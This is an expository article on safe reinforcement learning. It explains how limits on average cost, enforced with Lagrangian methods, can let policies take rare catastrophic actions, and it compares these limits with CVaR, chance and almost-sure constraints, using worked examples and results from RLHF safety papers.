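# Average safety, tail safety and the screening of individual actions in learned policies

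## Policies, costs and cost budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, using numerical feedback on its actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the program should do its task as well as it can while keeping the harm it causes below a stated level. Researchers have applied safe reinforcement learning to robots, driving, power grids, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of language models. The limit usually applies to the average harm over many runs, but it can also apply to the worst runs or to each action before the program carries it out. A program can meet one of these limits while failing another.

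### States, actions and episodes

At each step the program observes a *state*, a description of its situation. For a driving system, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The program then takes an *action*, such as braking. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to make some actions more probable and others less. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, from a starting state to an end such as arrival, a crash or a time limit.

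Each action produces two numbers, a *reward* that measures progress on the task and a *cost* that measures the harm or rule-breaking that actually occurred at that step. For example, in *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe training methods, a robot incurs a fixed cost when it exceeds a speed limit, leaves the permitted region or touches the ground with a forbidden limb. Other costs grow with the size of the violation, such as how far the robot has risen above a permitted height.

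A designer could subtract cost from reward and train on the result, but it is hard to choose how much reward a unit of harm should cancel. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives the example of a heating controller, where it is simpler to require a comfortable temperature and minimise energy use than to weigh comfort against energy in one formula. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) repeats another reason for using a threshold from earlier work, which is that safety requirements tend to saturate, so that once a system meets the threshold, lowering the cost further makes it no safer. That is plausible for a speed limit but much less so for injuries, where one fewer is always better.

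Most formulations also *discount* the future, multiplying a reward or cost that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a collision 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as one now. Discounting keeps sums finite when a task has no fixed end, but it gives later harms less weight, which is a problem if the limit is meant to cover a whole episode.

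### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical statement of the problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, those transition probabilities, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a discount factor. Write π for a policy, and rₜ and cₜ for the reward and cost at step t. The policy's expected return and expected total cost are

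R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that could occur, each weighted by its probability. Chance enters through the starting state, through the policy's own random choice of actions and through the way the world responds. The task is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the *cost budget*, the highest average total cost per episode that the designer allows. A problem with several kinds of harm can have a separate cost function and budget for each.

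Papers differ on whether to discount the cost as well as the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) discounts both. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts only the reward, as above. The undiscounted cost fits the everyday sense of a budget better, because a unit of harm uses up the same amount of the budget whenever it happens.

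The best policy under such a constraint may have to be random. Suppose the budget is 5, and a designer has one policy that costs 8 per episode on average and a less rewarding one that costs 2. The first is over budget, but using each in half of the episodes costs exactly 5 on average and yields more reward than using the second alone. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that an optimal policy sometimes needs such a mixture to meet its limits exactly, which a deterministic policy may be unable to do.

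The framework dates from the 1990s. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed it as the main formalism for research on safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing serious damage. It remains the usual starting point. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the best-known training methods for constrained problems and observes that they all constrain an expected value.

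### Training with a price on cost

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no place for a constraint. The most common remedy is a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ (lambda), which acts as a price on cost. Training maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and adjusts λ along the way. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays r − λc instead of r (with both sums discounted in the same way). At a price of zero the policy ignores cost. At a very high price it gives up almost any reward to avoid cost.

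The right price is unknown in advance, so the algorithm searches for it. It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and measures their average cost, Ĉ. It updates the policy to earn more reward net of the priced cost. It also updates the price by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where η (eta) is a small step size. Take a budget of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a current price of 1. A batch that averages 35 raises the price to 1.1, and a batch that averages 15 lowers it to 0.9. The documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used open-source library, gives this rule in *Lagrangian Methods*, and the code there feeds it the average cost per episode. No other feature of the costs enters the update. Two batches with the same average move the price by the same amount, however differently the harm is spread over their episodes.

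The rule also lowers the price when average cost is under budget, and the policy then drifts back toward actions with higher reward and higher cost. Training therefore tends to use up the budget, unless the most rewarding policy was within it from the start and the price has dropped to zero.

In the usual formulation, given in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy maximises the expression above while λ, held at zero or higher, minimises it. Under suitable conditions, the solution to this two-sided problem also solves the constrained one. In practice, λ adjusts late because it responds to violations that have already happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed the result on a simulated robot. Cost rose above the limit, λ increased late, cost fell, λ decreased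 late, and the cycle repeated throughout training. To damp these swings, they borrowed a method from industrial control in which λ responds to the size of the current violation and how fast cost is changing, as well as to the accumulated violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes both the plain rule and the 2020 version as special cases.

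Spoor and colleagues measured how close finished policies come to their cost budgets on eight simulated tasks with two cost limits each, training ten times per setting from different random starts. The plain update rule kept the mean cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings and overshot slightly in the other four, at worst reaching 27.75 against a limit of 25. The version with the extra control terms overshot in seven settings, once with a mean of 27.47 against a limit of 10, though they tried only one tuning of it and left the rate-of-change term at zero. Results varied a good deal between the ten runs, so some individual policies exceeded a limit that the average met. Spoor and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce a constraint, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a tighter limit than the one they need. Even so, the plain rule works roughly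 as intended, bringing average cost near d.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

An average summarizes a distribution of costs in one number. Describing the *tail* of that distribution, its rare and most costly outcomes, requires other measures. The two most common come from finance.

The *q-quantile* of cost is the smallest number z such that at least a share q of episodes have a cost of z or less. In finance, this is called value at risk. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of a fixed share of episodes, those with the highest costs. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the Coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that CVaR is identical to expected shortfall.

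Suppose 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing, eight cost 10 each and two cost 100 each. The total is 280, so the average is 2.8. The 0.95-quantile is 10, because 98 episodes cost 10 or less but only 90 cost less than 10. The CVaR at the worst 5% is the average cost of the five most costly episodes, two at 100 and three at 10. They add up to 230, so the CVaR is 46.

The definition of CVaR requires taking only three of the eight tied episodes. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against the popular belief that CVaR is the average of everything beyond the quantile. Averaging every episode that costs 10 or more would give 28, which is the CVaR of the worst 10%. When many episodes share the same cost, as they do when harm is binary, the calculation has to split the tied group.

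If the two worst episodes had cost 10,000 each instead of 100, the 0.95-quantile would still be 10, but the CVaR of the worst 5% would rise from 46 to 4,006. Sarykalin and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage only when the tail is estimated well. In the original case, two episodes account for 200 of the 230 units of cost in the worst 5%, and another sample of 100 episodes could easily include no episodes that costly, or five.

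There is an equivalent definition that needs no sorting. With X for the cost of an episode and α (alpha) for the share of worst episodes,

CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α.

In the example, the minimum is at z = 10. The average excess over 10 is 1.8, dividing that by 0.05 gives 36, and adding 10 gives 46 again. Methods that constrain CVaR during training use this form.

Different fields label CVaR differently. Sarykalin and colleagues index it by confidence level, so 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. Eckel and colleagues index it by the share in the tail, so CVaR 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, and a smaller number means a more extreme tail.

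### An example with four actions

A very small invented problem is enough to compare the different kinds of limit. Each episode consists of one decision among four actions, so discounting plays no part. An injury costs 1,000 and property damage costs 10. An episode ends with an injury, with property damage or with neither, and never with both. The budget is an average cost of 5 per episode. A trained policy gives the actions these probabilities:

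| Action | Policy probability | Reward | Injury risk | Damage risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.09 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| D (stop) | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost of an action is the probability of each harm times its cost, added up:

- A: 0.004 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10 = 4 + 0.1 = 4.1
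- B: 0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 10 = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3
- C: 0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7
- D: 0

An episode with action A costs 0, 10 or 1,000, so no single episode costs the average of 4.1. The probability of a cost of 1,000 is 0.004. Actions B and C carry the same risk of injury and differ in how often they damage property.

### Three questions about the same policy

The constraint C(π) ≤ d requires the average cost of the policy as a whole to be within budget. Checking it requires running a batch of episodes and averaging their costs. Eckel and colleagues point out that a few severe events and many mild ones can give the same result.

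Whether the worst episodes are acceptable depends on the distribution of cost across episodes, and one way to constrain them is to limit CVaR. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists other constraints, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that total cost stay under its limit with probability 1. CVaR is never lower than the average, so a policy whose CVaR is at most 5 also has an average of at most 5. But an average of at most 5 does not guarantee a CVaR of at most 5. The 100 episodes above have an average of 2.8 and a CVaR 0.05 of 46.

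The question *Is this action acceptable?* concerns one action in one state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy can satisfy its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions, so it checks each action against its own limit at the moment of execution. Any such check must rely on a prediction because it comes before the action, when there is no cost to record.

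## Why a policy within its average budget can still act catastrophically

A policy can meet its average budget and still injure someone for any of three reasons. A constraint on expected cost limits disasters only loosely. It also stops influencing training once the average is comfortably under budget. Finally, training produces few examples of the disasters that the average should count.

### Safe episodes offset disastrous ones

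When costs are never negative, a limit on the average does restrict how often disasters happen. Write C for the total cost of an episode and k for some high cost. Episodes that cost k or more add at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the average, and all other episodes add zero or more. So k × P(C ≥ k) can be no larger than the average, which in turn can be no larger than the budget d. Dividing by k gives

P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k.

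If a policy's average cost per episode must stay within a budget of 5 and an injury has a cost of 1,000, Markov's inequality implies that at most one episode in 200 can end in an injury.

A policy can reach that bound. If 0.5% of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 5 and the policy is within budget. Over 1,000 episodes, it would cause five injuries on average and have a less than 1% chance of causing none. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this weakness "expectation myopia" in *SteinGate*, because many safe episodes can balance a few catastrophic ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measures how cost is actually spread over the episodes of trained policies.

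Harmless behavior in common situations can offset harm in rare ones in the same way. Suppose a state comes up in 1% of episodes, and the policy's action there injures someone half the time. That action adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 to the average, so a policy that is harmless everywhere else could take it every time the state comes up and stay within budget.

### A slack budget sets the price of cost to zero

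At the solution of the constrained problem, the policy π and the price λ satisfy

λ × (C(π) − d) = 0.

This condition, known as *complementary slackness*, requires one of the two factors to be zero, so either the policy uses the whole budget on average, or the Lagrange multiplier is zero and the policy simply maximises reward.

In the four-action example, A has the highest reward, and always choosing it has an average cost of 4.1, which is within the budget of 5. Always choosing A is therefore the best policy under the constraint. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is zero, so the same policy would be best even if injuries had no cost. Over 1,000 decisions, this policy has a 98% chance of injuring someone at least once.

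The update rule for the penalty weight gives the same result. Suppose training starts with a weight of 1 and a step size of 0.01, and the policy always picks the action with the highest reward after subtracting the weighted penalty. A scores 10 − 4.1 = 5.9 and B scores 8 − 1.3 = 6.7, so the policy picks B. But B is well under budget, so the weight falls by 0.037 per update. After eight updates it is about 0.70. A scores higher than B once the weight is below 0.71, so the policy switches to A, which has eight times the injury risk. A is under budget too, so the weight keeps falling and reaches zero about 80 updates later.

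The mixed policy listed with the example is not optimal, and it leaves even more of the budget unspent on average. Its expected cost is

0.60 × 4.1 + 0.30 × 1.3 + 0.09 × 0.7 ≈ 2.91.

The policy's chance of causing an injury is about 0.0026 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 0.0026)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 93%, even though the policy is 2.09 below its average budget.

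*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) works out the same condition for language models. Its method can sample several complete answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest r − λc, where r is a helpfulness score from one learned model and c is a harmfulness score from another. It searches for the λ at which the average harmfulness score equals the budget. If choosing by helpfulness alone already meets the budget, the search returns zero, and the paper describes any higher λ as an unnecessary sacrifice of helpfulness. That is correct if meeting the budget is all the designer wants from safety, but not if the designer also cares about the worst answers.

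A tight budget keeps the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint above zero, so expected cost counts against each action. A large enough reward can still outweigh any risk, because the multiplier sets how much reward offsets each unit of expected cost but doesn't limit either one.

### Training rarely sees rare harms

So far the argument has used the true expected costs, but in practice training estimates them from samples. If the policy always takes A, a batch of 100 episodes contains no injury 67% of the time, and the measured average is then about 0.1 instead of 4.1. A single injury raises it to about 10. With 1,000 episodes the standard error is still about 2. Reducing the error to 0.45, which is half the gap between A's true cost and the budget, takes about 20,000 episodes.

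Sampling is more likely to miss rarer harms. An outcome that has a cost of 1,000,000 and happens once in a million episodes adds 1 to the true average, but a sample of 1,000 episodes has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Chemingui and colleagues add that the distribution of costs shifts as the policy changes during training, and that correlated samples carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

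The rarity of failures affects what the policy learns as well as what the designer measures. *VESPA* (2026) uses a verification tool to search for regions that a policy can reach and from which a future violation is inevitable. It then starts new training episodes from those regions, because ordinary training would reach them only by chance, if at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that as a policy improves, its data drift toward safe samples, and the network that predicts danger can lose its ability to recognise earlier failures. Its method therefore stores unsafe examples separately and keeps training on them.

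The clearest demonstration comes from language models. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. They trained a small model on one four-word prompt and limited its output to two tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly any further. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to generate bad outputs and then makes the first model less likely to produce them. It kept lowering the probability throughout training and reached a much lower final level. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so it did not show this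 difference.

RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs in more realistic tests, though the models were tiny by current standards, with 135 million and about one billion parameters. The advantage depended on ordinary training having little left to gain. Where ordinary training was still producing gains, running it for twice as long beat RePULSe by a wide margin.

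### The objection that injuries were priced too low

One could object that the example treats an injury as only 100 times as bad as property damage, and that with a proper weight the constraint would have excluded A. The table shows the best policy within the same budget of 5 for different injury weights.

| Injury cost | Damage cost | Best policy | Average reward | Chance of an injury in 1,000 decisions | Expected damage events in 1,000 decisions |
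|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | A always | 10 | 98% | 10 |
| 1,300 | 10 | A 0.922, B 0.078 | 9.84 | 98% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10 | B 0.862, D 0.138 | 7.17 | 35% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 100 | C 0.714, D 0.286 | 4.86 | 30% | 14 |

The objection is right about A. At an injury cost of 10,000, the expected costs are 40.1 for A, 5.8 for B, 5.2 for C and 0 for D. The best policy then takes B with probability 0.862 and stops otherwise, which uses the budget exactly. But a small increase in the injury cost, to 1,300, still leaves A with 92% of the probability, and A doesn't drop out completely until the injury cost reaches 8,400.

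The higher penalty also makes property damage about seven times as frequent, because B has an 8% risk of damage. C has the same injury risk as B and a quarter of the damage risk, but the best policy never uses it because switching from B to C would reduce the expected penalty by 0.6 and the reward by 2. A designer who finds an 8% risk unacceptable has to raise the penalty for damage as well, as in the last row, and check the new best policy again.

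If the severities, the reward and the budget were all correct, a policy that sometimes damages property would reflect the trade-off that the designer wanted. A suitable cost can even turn a constraint on the average into a limit on probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a cost for an episode with T + 1 steps, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of entering an unsafe state. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each step in a safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Without discounting, keeping the average total at or below zero means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ.

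The construction is stricter than necessary. With δ = 0.01, it rejects a policy that enters the unsafe region in 0.5% of episodes and stays there for ten steps, because the expected number of unsafe steps, 0.05, exceeds δ. It also limits the probability only on average across episodes, so a policy could still take a very dangerous action in a rare state.

The practical problem with the objection is that designers aren't given the right weights for different outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. A driving objective has to combine progress, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, passenger experience and effects on other people into one number, and the people affected will weigh these differently. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether such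 an objective matches those people's interests.

One of their checks looks for indifference points, such as the crash risk at which an objective ranks a risky trip equal to a safe alternative. The designer can then compare that risk with what people would accept. This check belongs to a group of three, and most of the published reward functions, in some cases all of them, failed the tests in that group. In the four-action example, an injury cost of 1,000 and a damage cost of 10 make a 1% chance of injury as bad as certain property damage. If the injury cost is 10,000, the equivalent chance is 0.1%. It is not obvious which injury cost a careful designer should choose.

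Tuning the numbers by trial and error takes repeated training runs. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) accept fixed penalties, where a designer adds a constrained quantity to the training objective with a chosen coefficient, for soft preferences but not for non-negotiable requirements. A coefficient sets a trade-off without specifying the level that the system must reach. In one of their examples, getting a neural network to the required 50% sparsity took seven complete training runs. In non-convex problems, a coefficient that works may not exist. A severity is a similar kind of coefficient, since it sets how much one harm counts against another, and changing one severity can disturb the balance among the rest.

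Severity scores learned from people can mark harmless answers as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examined a harm-scoring model trained partly on comparisons between pairs of answers. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the model still has to rank one as worse, which can push that answer's score into the unsafe range. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of the paper's cases, the model gave an unsafe score to an answer that only told the user to call a locksmith.

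Finally, assigning a very high cost to injury makes training erratic. At an injury cost of 10,000, a batch of 100 episodes of B contains no injury 95% of the time. The average cost per episode in such a batch is about 0.8, and the Lagrange multiplier λ falls by 0.042. A batch with one injury averages about 100.8 and raises λ by 0.96. Suppose λ starts at 1.03, where B and D have equal net reward. There is about a 30% chance that the next 24 batches contain no injury, which lowers λ enough to give A a higher net reward than B, even though A now costs 40.1 per episode. A smaller step size would slow this drift, but it would also slow the response to real violations.

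The objection holds in theory, but safety then depends on severity values that are hard to choose and on outcomes that rarely occur in training.

### Safety compensation in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer, using a reward model that learns to predict those preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) adds a cost model that scores how harmful an answer is. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the cost is a learned score rather than harm that has occurred. A positive score counts as unsafe, and zero or less as safe. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero.

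Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identified a problem with average safety constraints that they named *safety compensation*, in which very safe answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe.

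Negative costs make offsetting easier than in the earlier examples, because a safe answer can now subtract from the total. They also mean that Markov's inequality no longer applies. A model could give slightly unsafe answers, each with a cost of 0.1, to 99 prompts out of 100 and still meet the constraint if the remaining answer has a cost of −10.

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers above then contribute 0 and 5, so the safe one cannot cancel the unsafe one. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if no answer is unsafe. During training, the algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. Safe answers affect the model only through their helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty for their cost. The weight on that penalty can rise, up to a cap,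 but never falls. Because a good average cannot lower the weight, RePO also removes the problem of the slack budget.

One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with the usual constraint on average cost made it no safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The finished models were then compared with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that constrains expected cost.

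| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
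| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama has an average cost well below zero, yet the same cost model rates 23% of its answers unsafe, because safe answers offset the unsafe ones in the average. RePO does better, but it also lowered the average cost, by a lot for Llama, so part of its advantage may come from stronger pressure on cost in general and not from preventing offsets. The cost model that judged the answers also guided training. GPT-4, which judged a largely different set of prompts, found far more unsafe answers but also ranked RePO first.

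Taking the maximum before or after averaging can greatly change the penalty. RePO rectifies each cost and then averages, while Pandit and colleagues average first and penalize only the excess over the threshold. For costs of −10 and 5 with a threshold of zero, RePO's penalty term is 2.5 and theirs is zero. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, which rules out large negative costs, but low scores can still offset high ones. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample, and argue that constraining every possible answer would make training brittle.

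### Confidence in the average, and constraints on the distribution

Another line of work keeps the limit on average cost and tries to make sure the model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, split the prompts into two sets. They train on one set with a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the measured average cost. They then use the other set to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns no model.

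With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the proposed method had no failures in 30 trials. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a true failure rate of up to about 9.5% would still produce 30 clean trials at least 5% of the time. In another test, with one trial at each of five cost thresholds from 0 to −12, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

The guarantee covers the average score, so an accepted model can still give unsafe answers to individual prompts. It also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test, and that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The second assumption is weakest for rare, severe harms. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a safety test on 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of producing no catastrophic answers. In that case, the sample standard deviation will not reflect the risk.

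*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. Its method, RAD, compares the new model with the original quantile by quantile, matching the new model's worst answers with the original's worst, and so on down. RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. The designer can weight the quantiles equally or concentrate the weight on the costly end, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

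On a 3-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was *higher*, however, so the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. It was also somewhat less helpful. The choice of weights mattered too. A version with equal weights gave safe answers 92% of the time and one focused on a single quantile 88%, neither better than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a separate language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons, more harmful in 25%, and tied in the rest. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

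RAD does not fully rule out compensation either. Its constraint counts the quantiles where the new model improves and ignores those where it gets worse. With equal weights, large improvements in answers that were already safe could satisfy the constraint even if the worst answers became less safe. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by the required amount when no quantile gets worse, but the constraint does not enforce that condition. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct alternative, which trains the model to improve the average of the worst share of answers to each prompt.

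## Constraining the worst episodes instead of the average

A designer who worries about rare disasters can limit the costly episodes directly. There are three common ways to do this. With C for the total cost of an episode, d for the budget and α for a small share of episodes, they are:

- a *chance constraint*, which limits how often an episode goes over budget: P(C > d) ≤ α
- a *CVaR constraint*, which limits the average cost of the worst share α of episodes: CVaR ≤ d
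- an *almost-sure constraint*, which requires every episode to stay within budget: P(C ≤ d) = 1

### How the limits compare

The almost-sure constraint is the strictest. If no episode's cost exceeds d, the average cost of any group of episodes can't exceed d either, so the CVaR constraint holds for every α. A CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint with the same α and d. If more than a share α of episodes had costs above d, the worst share α would consist entirely of such episodes, and their average would also exceed d. A CVaR constraint also implies the ordinary limit on the average.

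None of these implications holds in reverse, and a limit on the average cost neither implies a chance constraint nor follows from one. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, give an example with two steps and a cost budget of 1.95. The policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step, and each move has a cost of 1. The average cost is 1.8, but in 81% of episodes the policy moves twice, for a cost of 2, and exceeds the budget. Conversely, if 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, the policy satisfies a chance constraint with α = 0.1 and d = 5, although its average cost is 50.

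A chance constraint does not account for the size of an overrun. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider it most useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and use CVaR when rare losses could be very large.

CVaR does restrict severity. For a cost k above the budget, episodes that cost k or more add at least k × P(C ≥ k)/α to the CVaR, so

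P(C ≥ k) ≤ αd/k.

With α = 0.1, a budget of 5 and an injury cost of 1,000, at most one episode in 2,000 can end in an injury, compared with one in 200 under a limit on the average. A policy with an injury rate of one in 2,000 still has a 39% chance of injuring someone at least once in 1,000 episodes.

The four-action example shows how much the choice of limit matters. The table gives the most rewarding policy under each limit, using the original costs of 1,000 for an injury and 10 for property damage.

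| Limit | Best policy | Average reward | Chance of an injury in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ≤ 5 | A always | 10 | 98% |
| P(cost > 5) ≤ 1% | A 0.714, D 0.286 | 7.71 | 94% |
| CVaR 0.1 ≤ 5 | C 0.714, D 0.286 | 4.86 | 30% |
| Cost ≤ 5 almost surely | D always | 2 | 0% |

Of the three actions that do any work, A does best under the chance constraint even though it is the most likely to injure someone, because an injury and a damaged fence each count as one violation. A's violation rate is 1.4%, compared with 8.05% for B and 2.05% for C.

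The CVaR constraint does much better, but a tighter budget on the average cost would do the same here. Whichever action the policy takes, fewer than 10% of episodes have any cost, so the worst 10% include all of the cost and CVaR 0.1 is exactly ten times the average. Limiting it to 5 is the same as limiting the average to 0.5. CVaR adds information about the spread of costs only when the share of episodes with some cost exceeds α.

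Under the almost-sure constraint, the policy can only stop, because every other action has some chance of a cost above 5. Even this constraint rules out an injury only because an injury costs more than the budget. If the budget were 1,000, the constraint would allow an injury in every episode.

### Training a policy on its tail

Chow and colleagues train on whole episodes, using the formula that defines CVaR as the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α. They learn z along with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. Only episodes whose cost C exceeds z add to the expectation. Training makes the actions in those episodes less likely, moves z toward the quantile where the tail begins, and raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above its limit. With α = 0.05, only about one episode in 20 falls in the tail, so the estimates are noisy.

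Later methods learn from single steps instead. They train an *actor*, which is the policy network, together with a critic that predicts the distribution of future cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The program acts in the task and stores each state, action, cost and next state.
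2. For a stored state and action, the critic predicts a set of quantiles of the discounted cost still to come.
3. The program computes targets for these predictions. It takes the quantiles predicted for the next state and the policy's next action, multiplies them by γ and adds the cost that actually occurred.
4. It corrects each quantile with a lopsided penalty. For the 0.9-quantile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where about 90% of targets lie below it.
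5. It averages the upper quantiles to estimate CVaR, and trains the actor to maximise predicted reward minus λ times that estimate. λ adjusts to that estimate instead of to average cost.

WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic) has a simpler critic that predicts only the mean and variance of future cost. Yang and colleagues assume that this cost is normally distributed, so CVaR 0.1 is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations.

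Both kinds of critic can be badly wrong about rare, severe harms. Action A in the example has a mean cost of 4.1 and a standard deviation of about 63. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a CVaR 0.1 of about 115, but the true figure is 41. For the worst 0.1% of episodes, it gives about 217, compared with a true figure of 1,000.

A quantile critic can fail more dangerously, by missing rare harms entirely. With 16 evenly spaced quantiles, a common choice, the highest is roughly the 0.97-quantile. If the critic fits the quantiles exactly, a harm with a probability below 3% changes none of them. Averaging the top four then gives a tail cost of 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C. The true averages for the worst 25% are 16.4, 5.2 and 2.8, so A, the most dangerous action, appears to have no tail cost. More quantiles would help, but only if training produced enough injuries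 to fit them.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, harm occurred often enough for the policies to learn from it. A simulated robot had to reach a goal on a fixed map, and each step in a hazardous area counted as 1 unit of harm, against a limit of 15. They trained each method three times and ran 100 test episodes per trained policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a penalty to keep average harm within a limit.

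| Method | Average cost | CVaR 0.1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
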